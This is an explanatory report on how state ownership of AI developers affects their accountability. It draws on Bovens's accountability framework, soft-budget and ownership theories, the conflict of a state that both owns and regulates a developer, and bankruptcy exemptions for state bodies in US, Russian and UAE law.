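# Accountability of state-owned AI developers: audit, insolvency and exemptions from ordinary controls

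## What state ownership of an AI developer means and which controls a company normally faces

A state-owned AI developer is a state-controlled organisation that trains AI models. The state may exercise control through shares, a statute or a state fund. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* reports that 126 of the world's 500 largest firms by revenue are state-owned, up from 34 in 2000. The biggest of them pump oil, run power grids or lend money. States' interest in advanced technology is newer. The US government has taken stakes in 41 companies during Donald Trump's second presidency, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) describes early talks about a public share in American AI firms.

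Some states exempt companies they own from rules that bind other firms, including rules on outside audit, public disclosure, tendering, competition and bankruptcy. If a state exempts an AI developer it owns from these rules, that raises the question of who can still hold the developer accountable.

### What it means to answer for a decision

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Mark Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of the word for almost any kind of good behaviour, and it lets one check whether a given organisation is accountable. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a minister, and it need not own or employ the actor. The consequences can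 be informal, such as a ruined reputation, but Bovens holds that without the possibility of consequences the actor is merely handing over information.

When a developer releases a new AI model, the developer is the actor and the forum might be a safety regulator. The developer has to tell the regulator which tests it ran, what it found and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. The regulator has to be able to challenge this account, for instance by asking for the raw results or questioning the engineer who ran the tests. It then reaches a view, which can lead to a fine, an order to withdraw the model or the end of somebody's career.

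A developer that posts its test results online and takes no questions is transparent, but on this definition it is not yet accountable, because no particular body has the right to question it. Control also differs from accountability. A minister who orders a release has power over the developer, and can use it without anyone giving an explanation. State ownership makes the two easy to confuse, since the owner clearly can give orders. If the minister told the laboratory to release the model, its managers will say that they obeyed, and the minister will then have to explain the decision, presumably to parliament. Bovens calls the difficulty of finding the responsible person in a large organisation the problem of many hands.

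Another difficulty is that accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact, and a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) cannot recall the copies. Bovens points out that people who expect a hostile judgement often change their plans beforehand, which helps here, but only if they believe the judgement will come.

### Forms of state ownership

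Governments can hold an AI developer closely or at a distance. From the closest form outwards:

- A government department or agency trains the model itself. It has no shares and its money comes from the budget, so it has no outside investors to satisfy and a bankruptcy court normally has nothing to do.
- A statutory corporation is a separate legal person that the legislature creates by a special act. Much depends on the wording of that act. The OECD survey links exemptions from ordinary rules to this form in particular.
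- A wholly owned company has the ordinary legal form of a company, with the state as its only shareholder. Company law applies unless another law overrides it, but nobody can take the company over and no outside shareholder can complain.
- A majority holding leaves the state in charge and lets other investors in. If the shares trade on a stock exchange, the exchange's disclosure rules apply as well. Most very large state firms lack this: 91 of the 126 have no listing.
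- A minority stake, such as the roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel that the US government holds, usually makes a company state-backed and no more. It can be silent or it can carry real power. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders was planning in 2026 would give the government votes and board seats in the largest AI companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*.
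- A golden share is a special share that carries a veto. Trump (2025), in a letter to an official, described holding one in the steelmaker U.S. Steel, with the ability to oversee the company's activities and keep its American plants running. PublicSource, a local news outlet, lists closing plants and moving jobs abroad among the decisions that the president can block.

A sovereign fund, or state-owned investment fund, can hold a stake of any size in an AI developer. The fund adds a layer between the developer and elected officials.

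The percentage of shares a state owns is therefore a poor guide to its influence. A veto over model releases would give a government more say over safety than a tenth of the shares, and could cost the government nothing. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance* (2024), a non-binding standard for governments that own companies, defines state ownership by control. An enterprise is state-owned if the state has most of the votes or an equivalent degree of decisive influence, such as the power to appoint most of the board. Whether a golden share reaches that level depends on the powers it gives. Outsiders will often struggle to tell, because countries tend to publish how many shares the state owns but seldom publish its veto powers, according to the OECD.

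Under this standard, genuine regulation does not count as ownership or control, however burdensome it is. Non-profit work in the general interest is generally not "economic activity", so the OECD's guidelines might not apply at all to a state laboratory that gave its models away.

A developer's legal form largely determines which controls apply to it, so it matters a great deal for who can question a decision about releasing a model afterwards. Ownership seems to matter less for who makes that decision. In 2026 the US government restricted access to a model from the private company Anthropic without owning any of the company, and the Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that authority over release now matters more than ownership.

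### The controls on a private company and on a public body

An ordinary company faces several forums at once, most of which care about money.

| Private control | What it can find out | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| External auditor | Whether the accounts give a fair picture of the finances | A critical opinion or a resignation, either of which alarms investors |
| Board and shareholders | For the board, nearly anything management knows; for shareholders, much less | A new chief executive, new directors, or a sale to a buyer who replaces both |
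| Lenders | Accounts, forecasts and whatever else the loan contract requires | Dearer credit, no credit, or a demand for early repayment |
| Bankruptcy court | Assets, debts and recent dealings | New management, a sale or closure |
| Market disclosure | Results and material risks, open to any reader | A lower share price, and lawsuits over false statements |
| Regulators | Whatever their statute lets them demand or inspect | Fines, orders, bans on a product |
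| Lawsuits | Internal documents and testimony that bear on the claim | Damages, or an order to stop |

Public bodies have their own controls. A state-owned company may face some of these as well as, or instead of, the controls that apply to private companies.

| Public control | What it can find out | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | In principle, almost anything inside a body that reports to the ministry | Instructions, a smaller budget, dismissal of its head |
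| Legislature | Testimony and papers from ministers and officials | New law, less money, pressure on a minister to resign |
| Supreme audit institution (the country's independent public auditor) | Whether the body spent public money lawfully and, in many countries, well | A critical report, usually without power to enforce it |
| Freedom of information law | Documents that a member of the public requests, minus secret or commercially sensitive ones | Disclosure only |
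| Inspector general (a watchdog attached to an agency) | Files, and what staff say in interviews | Recommendations, and referral to prosecutors |
| Judicial review | The legal basis of an official decision, and often the reasons for it | Annulment, and often an order to decide again |

Private controls do not ensure that a developer's models are safe. An auditor who signs a developer's accounts does not assess whether its model helps people write malware, and a lender may well prefer an early release to a careful one. But auditors and lenders have their own motives to act. A bank calls in a loan because it wants its money back, and it does not need a politician's permission.

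Most of the public controls need a politician to act. Bovens notes that audit offices and ombudsmen can expose mismanagement but usually cannot force anyone to fix it. They depend on parliament to press the minister, who then has to press the agency. If the government is proud of its national AI laboratory, that pressure could easily weaken. A legislature also has fewer means of control when it never authorised the holding. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, told CBS News that the administration built its portfolio of company stakes without legislation, which means Congress had no statute in which to set terms.

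### Replacing a control and removing one

An exemption from company rules may replace a private control with a public one, or it may remove the private control without replacing it. An exemption therefore does not necessarily make a developer less accountable.

In 51% of the jurisdictions that the OECD surveyed, state-owned firms have an independent external audit by a qualified auditor. In 15%, the supreme audit institution audits them instead, so someone outside the company still examines the accounts. Whether this is an adequate replacement is debatable, and under the OECD's own guidelines, state audit procedures do not substitute for an independent external audit. In the remaining 34%, only some state-owned firms get an external audit, and it is unclear from the percentage whether the others have a public auditor or none at all.

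According to the OECD, 37 of 45 jurisdictions also apply the same insolvency rules to all or most of their commercial state firms as to private ones. Another four do so for some firms, and Brazil, Costa Rica, Korea and the United States have different rules. In Costa Rica, the legislature reviews the insolvency process because statutes created the firms, so a political body takes over part of a court's role. The figure of 37 probably overstates how many countries expose their state firms to bankruptcy in practice, because many of these firms are formally subject to bankruptcy law but their creditors have no way to start the proceedings.

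Controls can also weaken without any legal exemption. Lenders who expect the state to pay have little reason to monitor the borrower. This is part of what economists call the soft budget constraint, in which a loss-making organisation has less reason to avoid losses because it expects to be rescued. Regulators may also hesitate to act against a company their own government owns, which DeHaven compares to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that a government cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority without firewalls between those roles, and that any public stake in an AI company should therefore come with no exemption from liability, insolvency, competition or safety rules. The OECD recommends much the same for state firms that do business in a market.

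State ownership without exemptions arguably increases the number of bodies a company must answer to. A listed company with a state majority answers to its auditor, lenders and stock exchange, and also to a minister, a parliament and perhaps a public auditor. Wide exemptions are not the norm on paper, since 43 of 54 jurisdictions in the OECD survey give state firms regulatory treatment similar or equal to that of private firms. A state-owned AI developer without exemptions might therefore have to explain more of its conduct than a private rival.

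It is less clear how much the extra forums improve accountability. Bovens describes public bodies that answer to many forums, each with its own standards, and a developer could satisfy the forums that review its spending while nobody competent examines its model. The chain of responsibility is also long. According to the OECD, it runs from management through the board, the ownership entity (the ministry, agency or fund that exercises the state's rights as shareholder), other ministries and the government to the legislature. Citizens, the supposed owners at the end of the chain, cannot sell their stake as shareholders can.

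A public control replaces a private one only if the person or body exercising it has access to comparable facts, the power to impose serious penalties, and independence from whoever runs the developer. A minister who takes over the job of a board has the access and the power, but is not an independent check on a release that the same minister ordered.

### Frontier models and the people outside

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and some laws define the category by the amount of computation used in training. Because such a model is general-purpose, it has dangerous abilities as well as useful ones. A system that helps programmers repair software can also help an attacker find its vulnerabilities. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public for this sort of reason and gave it only to selected technology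 companies and organisations responsible for critical software. If a state-owned developer released a comparable model with weak safeguards, the damage might fall on a hospital in another country, whose patients are not shareholders in the developer, or taxpayers or voters in the state that owns it. Shareholders and lenders protect their own money, and ministers and legislatures answer to voters at home. The patients would have to rely on regulators and lawsuits, and a foreign state may plead immunity in court. An exemption from safety regulation or liability therefore matters far more to them than an exemption from financial audit.

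### Kinds of evidence

Hardly any of the evidence on these questions comes from AI developers. Most of it concerns other state companies. Economic theory can explain why managers of companies that cannot go bankrupt might behave differently, and in which direction, but not by how much. Statutes and court rulings establish who is exempt and which forum, if any, takes over, but not whether that forum ever uses its powers. Statistical comparisons of public and private operators come closest to measuring an effect. However, states do not pick companies to own at random, so a gap in safety or honesty may reflect the industry, or the condition of the firm when the state acquired it. Case reports trace a failure step by step and often show how a control broke down, but investigators seldom write up companies where nothing went wrong, so these reports cannot show how common failure is. The only direct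 evidence about AI is the documents that state-backed developers publish today, and these are thin. When a safety report is missing from a developer's website, an outsider cannot tell whether the developer did the work without publishing it or never did it.

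## What economic theory predicts when a state-owned developer cannot fail

Around 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai described how state firms in socialist economies could lose money year after year and stay open. Their managers expected the state to cover any loss, so profit had little influence on their decisions. Kornai called this the soft budget constraint. Under a hard budget constraint, an organisation that keeps spending more than it earns has to shrink or close.

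Economists at first explained soft budgets mostly by politics, as when a government props up a failing factory because it fears unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) offered an explanation that does not depend on politics. The funder in its model cares only about money and decides sensibly at each step given what it knows, but still ends up paying for bad projects. If this explanation is right, putting competent and honest officials in charge of a state-owned AI developer would not remove the problem.

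### Why the state pays the second 100

Suppose the managers of a state-owned developer ask their ministry for 100 to pay for a training run, the long computation that produces a model. The ministry agrees, although it cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one. The managers spend the 100 without producing a usable model, then report that another 100 would produce one worth 130.

| Decision | Total spent | Return | Result |
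|---|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start, then stop | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| Start, then pay again | 200 | 130 | −70 |

The first 100 is lost whatever the ministry does now. Paying another 100 to get 130 gains 30, so the ministry pays, even though the project as a whole loses 70.

The managers were fairly sure from the start that the run would need twice the money. Dewatripont and Maskin assume that managers benefit from a finished project, for instance through their reputation, and lose out if the funder abandons it, because they put effort into setting it up. Managers who expected the ministry to stop at 100 would therefore never have proposed the run, and the ministry would have lost nothing. They would not believe an announcement that the ministry never pays twice, because they can work out that carrying out this threat would cost the ministry 30.

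Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to split the money between lenders. Suppose the first lender has only 100, so a second lender has to put up the rest. The first lender can raise the value of the finished project by monitoring it closely, but the second lender can't see how much monitoring it does. Because the first lender has to give up part of the return, it gains less from monitoring and does less of it. The expected return falls, say from 130 to 90. Nobody would lend 100 to get back 90, so the run stops, and managers who foresee this don't propose it. Two lenders therefore end up with better projects than one would, because they would monitor a bad project less well.

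Each stage costs 1 in the model's units. Whenever finishing a bad project returns more than 1 to a single funder but less than 1 to a pair of lenders, only the single funder finances bad projects. Here the returns are 1.3 for the single funder and 0.9 for the pair.

A government that cares about the general good does worse still. Suppose finishing the run would return only 80 in money but would also give the managers a benefit worth 30. A profit-seeking lender stops, since 80 is less than the 100 needed to finish. A ministry that counts everyone's benefit continues, since 110 is more than 100, and the project ends up 90 short of its total cost even with the managers' benefit included. A ministry that also counted national prestige would stop even less often.

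A soft budget comes from a funder that has plenty of money and needs nobody else's consent to spend it. Dewatripont and Maskin describe the centre in a planned economy as too liquid, because it can print money to refinance projects. A private laboratory inside a very rich company could have a soft budget for the same reason, although even a rich parent company has limited funds. A state-owned developer that had to raise half its money from private lenders might have quite a hard budget, as long as those lenders did not count on a state rescue.

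Hard budgets can also block good projects. A run that costs 200 and returns 300 may look exactly like the bad one at the halfway point. Dispersed lenders who expect the worst then refuse to continue either, so capable managers stick to quick projects with modest returns. Dewatripont and Maskin show that an economy can settle into this pattern or into one where large funders back long projects and accept some bad ones. If nine out of ten half-finished runs would return 300 and the tenth 130, a funder that always pays the second 100 makes a net gain of 830 over the ten. Funding long projects this way can leave everyone better off when capable managers are common enough and the projects pay well enough.

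A developer with a soft budget could continue safety research that a private rival short of cash would cut, since some of that research may take years and produce nothing to sell along the way. The model covers only financial losses, so it gives no direct reason to expect a state-owned developer to be careless about harm.

Dewatripont and Maskin's logic does extend to one safety decision, though they do not discuss it. Suppose the ministry has paid the full 200 and a late test then shows that the model is dangerous. Releasing it would bring in 130, and withholding it would bring in nothing. Even if the ministry had promised to withhold any model that failed its tests, it would now stand to gain 130 by reinterpreting the result. A private developer that had spent its own money would face the same temptation. In either case, the threat to withhold the model is believable only if the decision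 is made by someone who would not receive the 130.

### Trading favours for subsidy

Shleifer and Vishny (1994), in *Politicians and Firms*, argue that most state firms are inefficient because politicians want them to be, and that the politicians generally know about the waste. They cite the Concorde, which French politicians preferred to an airliner with a broader market, and the state bank Crédit Lyonnais, which lost billions on dubious loans to friends of the Socialist party.

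Their model describes a bargain between a politician and a manager. The politician wants the firm to do something it would not otherwise do, which in the model is hiring unneeded workers who repay the politician with votes. The manager wants money, which the politician can offer as a subsidy from the treasury. Because this is public money, spending a dollar of it hurts the politician less than losing a dollar of their own would.

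Suppose the unneeded jobs cost the firm 10 in wages and are worth 6 to the politician. Securing a subsidy of 11 for the firm means arguing with the finance ministry, which the politician counts as a loss of only 5.5. The politician gains 0.5, the manager gains 1, and taxpayers lose 11. An AI developer might instead provide a data centre in a marginal constituency, a launch timed for an election, or a chatbot that softens criticism of the government's record.

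An auditor's report would let honest ministers correct waste they didn't know about. But a minister who asked for the waste learns nothing new from a confidential report, so only publication or a report to some other body is likely to help.

Who controls the firm's decisions matters more in the model than who receives its profits. Leaving aside bribes, Shleifer and Vishny reach these results:

- When control passes from politicians to managers, the firm hires fewer unneeded workers. Subsidies go up, however, because the politician now has to buy what used to be free.
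- When private investors receive the profits but politicians keep control, the firm can become more wasteful than before. The politician can make the investors pay for the favour and leave the treasury alone. A private AI developer subject to a government veto could end up in this position.
- Once managers have control, selling the state's shares makes a further difference only if the firm is profitable. Voters would object to a subsidy for rich shareholders, whereas a loss-making firm can always say that it is saving jobs. A developer that is still losing money would probably keep its subsidies under private ownership.

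If a politician and a manager could bribe each other without limit, ownership would not affect staffing or subsidies, because the two would agree on whatever benefited them most jointly and split the gains in cash. Shleifer and Vishny consider limited bribery more realistic, because bribes are illegal and courts do not enforce them.

Billon and Gillanders (2015), in *State Ownership and Corruption*, tested a simplified version of the model on data about firms. A one percent increase in state ownership was associated with firms making about $125 less in informal payments per year. This correlation fits the case where politicians have control, because a state firm has less private profit for them to extract. Few bribes would not show that a developer is politically independent, since a minister who can already instruct it has little need to be paid by it.

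### Many principals

Economists call someone who acts on another's behalf an agent, and the person they act for a principal. A state-owned developer has many principals because a long chain of people connects the citizens to its managers. Everyone in between is an agent of the level above and a principal of the level below, and may have aims of their own.

The OECD's guidelines describe two opposite ways state ownership can go wrong. Politicians may interfere so much that nobody can tell who is responsible for a decision, or the state may be so passive that managers run the company for their own benefit. Both can happen in the same company, for example if a minister dictates a launch date but takes no interest in how the developer tests the model.

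*Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* (Gailmard 2009) shows why extra overseers may not catch more, even when they all want the same thing. In its model, two legislative overseers watch one agency carry out a project. They see what the project costs, but only the agency knows how much of the cost was unavoidable. Either overseer can pay for an audit, which may or may not reveal that amount, and both see the result.

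Suppose an audit costs 10 and is worth 8 to each of two overseers. It is worth 16 to them together, but neither will pay 10 to receive 8, so there is no audit. Better auditing methods do not reliably solve this. Gailmard finds that they can give each overseer more reason to wait for the other, and in some cases leave the two worse off overall. At other costs, the overseers do audit as much as they jointly want.

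An overseer is more willing to audit when it gains something the other overseers cannot share, such as press coverage. This suggests that a state-owned developer would face plenty of scrutiny over its travel expenses but much less over the quality of its safety tests. Checking those tests takes scarce specialists and a lot of computing, and the ministry, the state fund and the parliamentary committee could each reasonably hope that another will do it.

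Small shareholders in a private company have the same reason to leave the checking to others. But they have a remedy that citizens lack. A buyer who thinks the managers are doing badly can acquire the company, replace them and keep the whole gain.

However, having many principals may improve financial discipline. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that renegotiation gets harder with each party that has to agree. If a rescue needed the consent of the finance ministry, the legislature and an independent fund, the developer's managers would have more reason to fear a refusal. Dividing authority could therefore harden a developer's budget constraint while weakening scrutiny of its models. A government would presumably do best to require several bodies to approve a rescue and give one body a clear duty to inspect the models.

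### The case for public ownership

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) gives what is probably the best theoretical argument for a state-owned developer. Shleifer and Vishny also wrote the work on political favours, so they are not naive about governments.

The argument starts from the fact that no contract covers everything. Oliver Hart illustrates this with a power plant built next to a coal mine. The two firms can sign a contract that fixes the quantity, quality and price of coal for many years, but things will still happen that the contract doesn't cover. The owner of the asset then has the right to decide what to do.

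In the 1997 model, a manager runs a service for the government and can put effort into two things the contract does not mention: cutting costs, which also lowers quality, and improving quality. A private owner can cut costs without approval and keeps the savings. To be paid for an improvement, the private owner has to negotiate with the government, and they split the gain equally. A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change and receives at most half of the net gain, or less if the government could easily have someone else carry out the idea.

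Write c′ for the extra saving from one more unit of effort on cost cutting, b′ for the quality that this destroys, and q′ for the extra quality from one more unit of effort on improvement. Let λ, a number from 0 to 1, measure how hard the public manager is to replace. A unit of effort costs the manager 1, so effort stops at these points:

| | Cost cutting | Quality improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | q′ = 1 |
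| Private owner | c′ = 1 | q′/2 = 1 |
| Public owner | λ(c′ − b′)/2 = 1 | λq′/2 = 1 |

The private owner ignores the damage from cost cutting, b′, and so cuts too much. The public manager takes the damage into account but gains little from cutting costs or improving quality, and so does too little of both. Costs are always lower under private ownership, while quality can be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues conclude that public ownership is better when the damage from cost cutting is nearly as large as the savings, and either quality improvements matter little or public managers have about as much reason to make them as private owners do.

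Safety work can be treated as the quality that the contract leaves out. Suppose skipping a month of safety testing would save a developer 10 and add 40 to the expected harm to other people. A private owner who will not have to pay for that harm would skip the testing, while a state that counts the harm would not. Hart and colleagues assume that the damage never exceeds the saving, so this example is more favourable to public ownership than their model.

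Suppose also that a researcher-manager could develop a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model, worth 10 to the public, with effort that costs the manager 4. A private owner receives half the benefit, 5, and develops it, while a public manager with λ at one half receives 2.5 and does not. The private owner's advantage depends on the government paying for the improvement. If no customer or government pays for safer models, a private developer's only reasons to invent safety methods are its reputation and its fear of regulation.

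### When the argument holds for AI

The argument depends on safety being hard to specify, which it partly is. Hart and colleagues applied their model to prisons, for which an American accreditation body had 463 standards. Most required a prison to have a written policy on some matter without saying what it should contain. A law that requires an AI developer to publish a safety policy has the same gap. A regulator can specify that a model must refuse certain requests in a given test, but it can hardly specify how thoroughly testers should look for failures nobody has thought of.

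Hart and colleagues argue against private operation of maximum-security prisons but favour private weapons makers. A government can write performance requirements for a weapon, and innovation is very important in weapons design. AI safety seems to fall between the two. It resembles prisons in that outsiders cannot see much of the work, and weapons in that existing methods are imperfect and someone has to invent better ones. The model therefore does not clearly favour either state or private development of frontier AI.

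The safety advantage of state ownership also depends on managers not keeping the savings from cost cuts. This is plausible for a government laboratory whose staff earn fixed salaries. It is much less plausible for a state-owned company with profit targets, bonuses and a board that can approve cost cuts by itself, because its managers are in nearly the same position as a private owner. Governments often give state firms this commercial freedom to make them more efficient, but they may lose that safety advantage by doing so.

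Competition can make up for the weaknesses of private ownership when customers can judge quality and switch suppliers. This works poorly for AI safety because buyers cannot easily see how carefully a developer tested its model, and many of the people at risk are not buyers.

The most doubtful assumption is that the state takes the harm into account. Hart and colleagues first assume that the government represents society's interests, then relax that assumption. They find that corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a buyer will pay a larger bribe for lasting control than a replaceable manager will for a job. Politicians who use public jobs to reward supporters privatise too little. Neither case covers a government that is racing a rival state to build the most capable model.

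In the earlier example, skipping the month of testing saves 10 and causes 40 of expected harm. If ministers also believe that a month's lead over the rival is worth 50, they approve the cut, because the total benefit of 60 exceeds the harm. If half the harm would fall on foreigners whom the ministers ignore, a lead worth anything above 10 is enough. The government is then the party that most wants to cut safety, and as owner it can do so without negotiating. Hart and colleagues make a related argument for keeping foreign policy in government hands. They think the government often needs to change course and should not have to pay for a contractor's consent each time.

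A private developer in the same race has commercial reasons to hurry and may share the government's fear of the rival, but it can refuse uses it objects to. *The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter scenarica, mentions that Anthropic declined certain surveillance and autonomous-weapons uses of its models. The head of a state laboratory who objected to such a use could resign, but would have far less chance of stopping it. Hart and colleagues' argument therefore supports public ownership mainly when the state is not racing, takes harm to outsiders into account, and employs managers who gain nothing from cutting corners.

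### When the owner is also the regulator

A government that both owns and regulates a developer loses money when it restricts the developer's models. scenarica calculates the loss for the proposed 5% public stake in OpenAI, which would be worth $42.6 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If a safety agency held back a model for six months and the company's value fell by 10%, the public stake would lose about $4.3 billion. If the state owned the whole company, it would lose about $85 billion.

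Even the smaller sum would appear in somebody's accounts. The official who manages the stake has a duty to protect its value, and can object to the delay without being corrupt or careless. The harm that the delay might prevent has no market price, and if the delay works, nobody observes that harm. Over many such decisions, the side that can point to a loss in the accounts will probably win more often than it should.

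One objection to this argument, which scenarica treats rather lightly, is that a tax on profits gives the state a similar interest. A government that takes 20% of a developer's profits in tax loses more from a delay than one that takes 5% as a shareholder. The main difference is that a shareholding has a price and a manager who can speak up for it, whereas tax revenue comes from thousands of companies and no official has the job of defending one company's contribution. A small non-voting stake held by a distant fund might therefore do little harm, while a large one held by the regulating ministry could do a lot.

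scenarica also argues that AI is a special case, because with banks and carmakers the regulator and the shareholder both want a healthy company. That overstates the contrast. Pollution rules cost a state-owned factory money too, and Shleifer and Vishny observe that state firms were often among the worst polluters, particularly in Eastern Europe. AI differs more in the size of the possible harm and in how much of a developer's value may depend on a single release.

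Fines also work less well against a company that the state owns outright, because they move money from one public account to another. If the treasury then raises the developer's budget by the amount of the fine, the developer loses nothing and its managers suffer only embarrassment. The OECD also warns of friction inside the government when a regulator acts against a state-controlled company.

Private developers can also put pressure on regulators, through lobbying, political donations and job offers. This is largely consistent with Shleifer and Vishny's model, in which politicians and managers strike bargains whether the firm is public or private. Hart and colleagues give the example of an immigration detention centre in New Jersey where there was a riot in 1995. Its private operator, ESMOR, lobbied politicians and donated to them to win contracts, and told its guards not to share information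 with the immigration officials on site. ESMOR also broke the staff training terms of its contract, and the immigration service did not do all it could to enforce them.

Private ownership does not guarantee enforcement, then, but it puts a different kind of pressure on regulators than state ownership does. A private developer has to pay for its lobbying, its rivals and critics can lobby against it, and journalists can report its donations. A state shareholding creates pressure without anyone spending money or hiding anything. A state-owned developer's managers can also lobby, and they already have access to ministers. However, a state that wants its own laboratory to be careful can order it to be, whereas a private developer can fight a restriction in court for years. On balance, state ownership seems likely to weaken enforcement somewhat, most of all where the same minister is responsible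 for both the regulator and the state's shares.

### Predictions that evidence could test

These theories make claims about state ownership in general, so data from other industries can count for or against them.

- **Weaker financial discipline.** State firms should continue failing projects for longer than comparable private firms, and managers should propose more of them. The gap should be smaller where a rescue needs the consent of several independent funders. Evidence that governments abandon half-finished projects as readily as private lenders do would count against the theory.
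- **No consistent effect on safety.** Public operators should do better on routine care that is hard to specify and tempting to cut, and worse at adopting new safety methods. Their advantage should shrink when managers have profit targets, or when the government itself is in a hurry. A large and uniform safety gap in either direction, across industries and countries, would suggest that the theory leaves out something important.
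- **Weaker enforcement by regulators.** For the same violation, state-owned operators should face fewer penalties, and smaller or later ones. A simple count of fines cannot test this, because few fines could also mean few violations. A researcher needs an independent measure of how often each kind of operator breaks the rules.

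## What is lost when bankruptcy law does not apply

A company that cannot pay its debts normally goes before a court, and an outsider may take it over. If a state-owned AI developer is exempt from this, its managers have less to fear from a failed training run, because nothing forces the ministry to stop paying. The public also loses a rare chance to have a failed company's records examined by someone independent of both its managers and the minister.

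### How insolvency law controls an ordinary company

Lenders have most reason to watch a borrower when they could lose their money. Many ask for regular accounts and for security, meaning the right to take certain property if the company does not pay. When Bulb Energy, a British gas and electricity supplier, went into insolvency in November 2021, a secured lender put Bulb's parent company into administration on the same day. In administration, an outside specialist takes over a failing company. The lender chose the administrator itself, according to *Investigation into Bulb Energy* (2023) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

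Bankruptcy law also puts pressure on directors as a company nears failure. A British court can make them pay towards a failed company's debts if they kept trading after they should have known that insolvency was unavoidable. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave directors a deadline in its *Federal Decree-Law No. (9) of 2016 concerning Bankruptcy*, which a newer law has replaced. A company that had stopped paying its debts for more than 30 working days in a row could no longer apply for a court-supervised settlement with its creditors.

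To apply, the company had to give the court its accounts for the past year, forecasts of cash flow and profit for the next twelve months, a list of known creditors with the amount it owed each, and a list of its assets with approximate values. An AI developer filing such papers would have to reveal how much it owed for computing and what it thought its model weights were worth. How much of this the public sees depends on the country. In the United States, anyone can generally read bankruptcy papers, but a court can seal trade secrets and confidential research. A developer would probably try to keep its safety test results secret on those grounds.

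The court then appoints an outsider, usually called a trustee or administrator. The 2016 UAE law barred creditors, relatives of the debtor, and anyone who had worked for the company or audited it in the previous two years from the role. The US Bankruptcy Code, in govinfo's *Title 11—Bankruptcy*, defines a "disinterested person" similarly but also excludes shareholders, so a ministry that owned shares in a failed developer would not qualify. In the UAE, the trustee inventoried the company's assets and could demand information about its business from anyone who had it.

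Bankruptcy law also provides for an inquiry into what went wrong. The UAE government's *Federal Decree-Law No. (51) of 2023 Promulgating the Financial and Bankruptcy Law* (2023) lets court officials summon employees, clients or anybody else to answer questions about the company, and lets the court stop directors from travelling. American law lets a trustee reclaim payments to insiders from further back than payments to other creditors. Insiders include any entity, including a government, with at least 20% of the company's votes. If the US government held that share of the votes in a private developer that failed, a trustee could investigate the government's own dealings with it.

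Finally, the law ranks the claims. The Civil Code of the Russian Federation puts people whose life or health the organisation harmed first, followed by employees, then taxes, then everyone else. Secured lenders are mostly paid first from the property securing their loans, although earlier claims from injured people and employees still come ahead of them. Somebody injured by a failed developer's model could be fairly well placed to recover money under these rules if the developer had any assets left.

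The people involved in a bankruptcy may learn whether a model is safe, although none of them has the job of checking. An administrator who wants to sell a model has to find out whether anyone is likely to sue over it, and a careful buyer will ask for the test results. This happens only if the developer runs out of money, so a profitable developer with a terrible safety record would avoid it.

### How laws exempt state bodies

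Exemptions differ in how a state body gets one and in who decides.

| Law | State bodies outside bankruptcy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| US Bankruptcy Code | Federal departments, agencies and "instrumentalities", and those of foreign states | Congress, through the definition, and courts in doubtful cases |
| Russian Civil Code, public-law companies | All of them | Parliament, through the Code |
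| Russian Civil Code, state corporations | Any whose founding law does not allow bankruptcy | Parliament, separately for each corporation |
| UAE law of 2016 (repealed) | Government-owned companies outside company law, unless they opted in | Whoever wrote the company's founding documents |
| UAE law of 2023 | Companies with a government stake whose founding law or documents contain their own insolvency rules | Whoever writes that law or those documents |

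The US exemption depends on legal status. Under the Bankruptcy Code, only a "person or municipality" can be a debtor, and the definition of a person leaves out governmental units. A federal agency that trained its own models therefore could not go bankrupt, however large its debts. A company in which the government owns shares is harder to classify, because governmental units include federal instrumentalities and the Code does not define "instrumentality". A 10% holding would be unlikely to make a company an instrumentality, but full ownership combined with a public mission might. A laboratory owned by California would be treated differently, because the Code counts a state's agencies and instrumentalities as municipalities, which have their own bankruptcy chapter.

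Under article 65 of Russia's Civil Code, a state corporation can be declared bankrupt only if the federal law that created it allows this. Parliament therefore decides when it sets up the corporation, before anyone knows how well it will do. Public-law companies and state institutions can never be declared bankrupt.

Bodies exempt from bankruptcy law can still close. The state, as founder, appoints a liquidation commission and approves its balance sheets. The commission has to publish a notice and give creditors at least two months to submit claims, and a creditor whose claim it rejects can sue. If the money runs out, an ordinary company's commission has to apply to a court for bankruptcy, but an exempt body's commission shares out what is left. Claims that remain unpaid lapse unless somebody else is liable for them.

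The UAE changed its bankruptcy law in 2023. The earlier law covered ordinary companies automatically, but it covered government-owned companies outside company law only if their founding documents opted in. The new law drops the opt-in and excludes companies that a government owns "wholly or partially" if their founding law or documents provide special rules for settling debts or for bankruptcy. The UAE government's online summary, *UAE law on bankruptcy*, describes the exclusion in the same way. The law sets no minimum stake, so on a literal reading a developer in which the government held 1% could exempt itself by including such rules in its founding documents.

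Under this provision, an exempt company must at least have some insolvency rules of its own. There may also be a way to avoid bankruptcy law without having any such rules. The UAE government's *Federal Decree Law No. (32) of 2021 on Commercial Companies* (2021) allows a wholly government-owned company to opt out of company law by stating this in its founding documents. Since the bankruptcy law applies to companies under company law, a company that opted out would seem to fall outside both, though a court might read the two laws differently. The company would have to return to company law if it sold shares to the public or listed them on an exchange.

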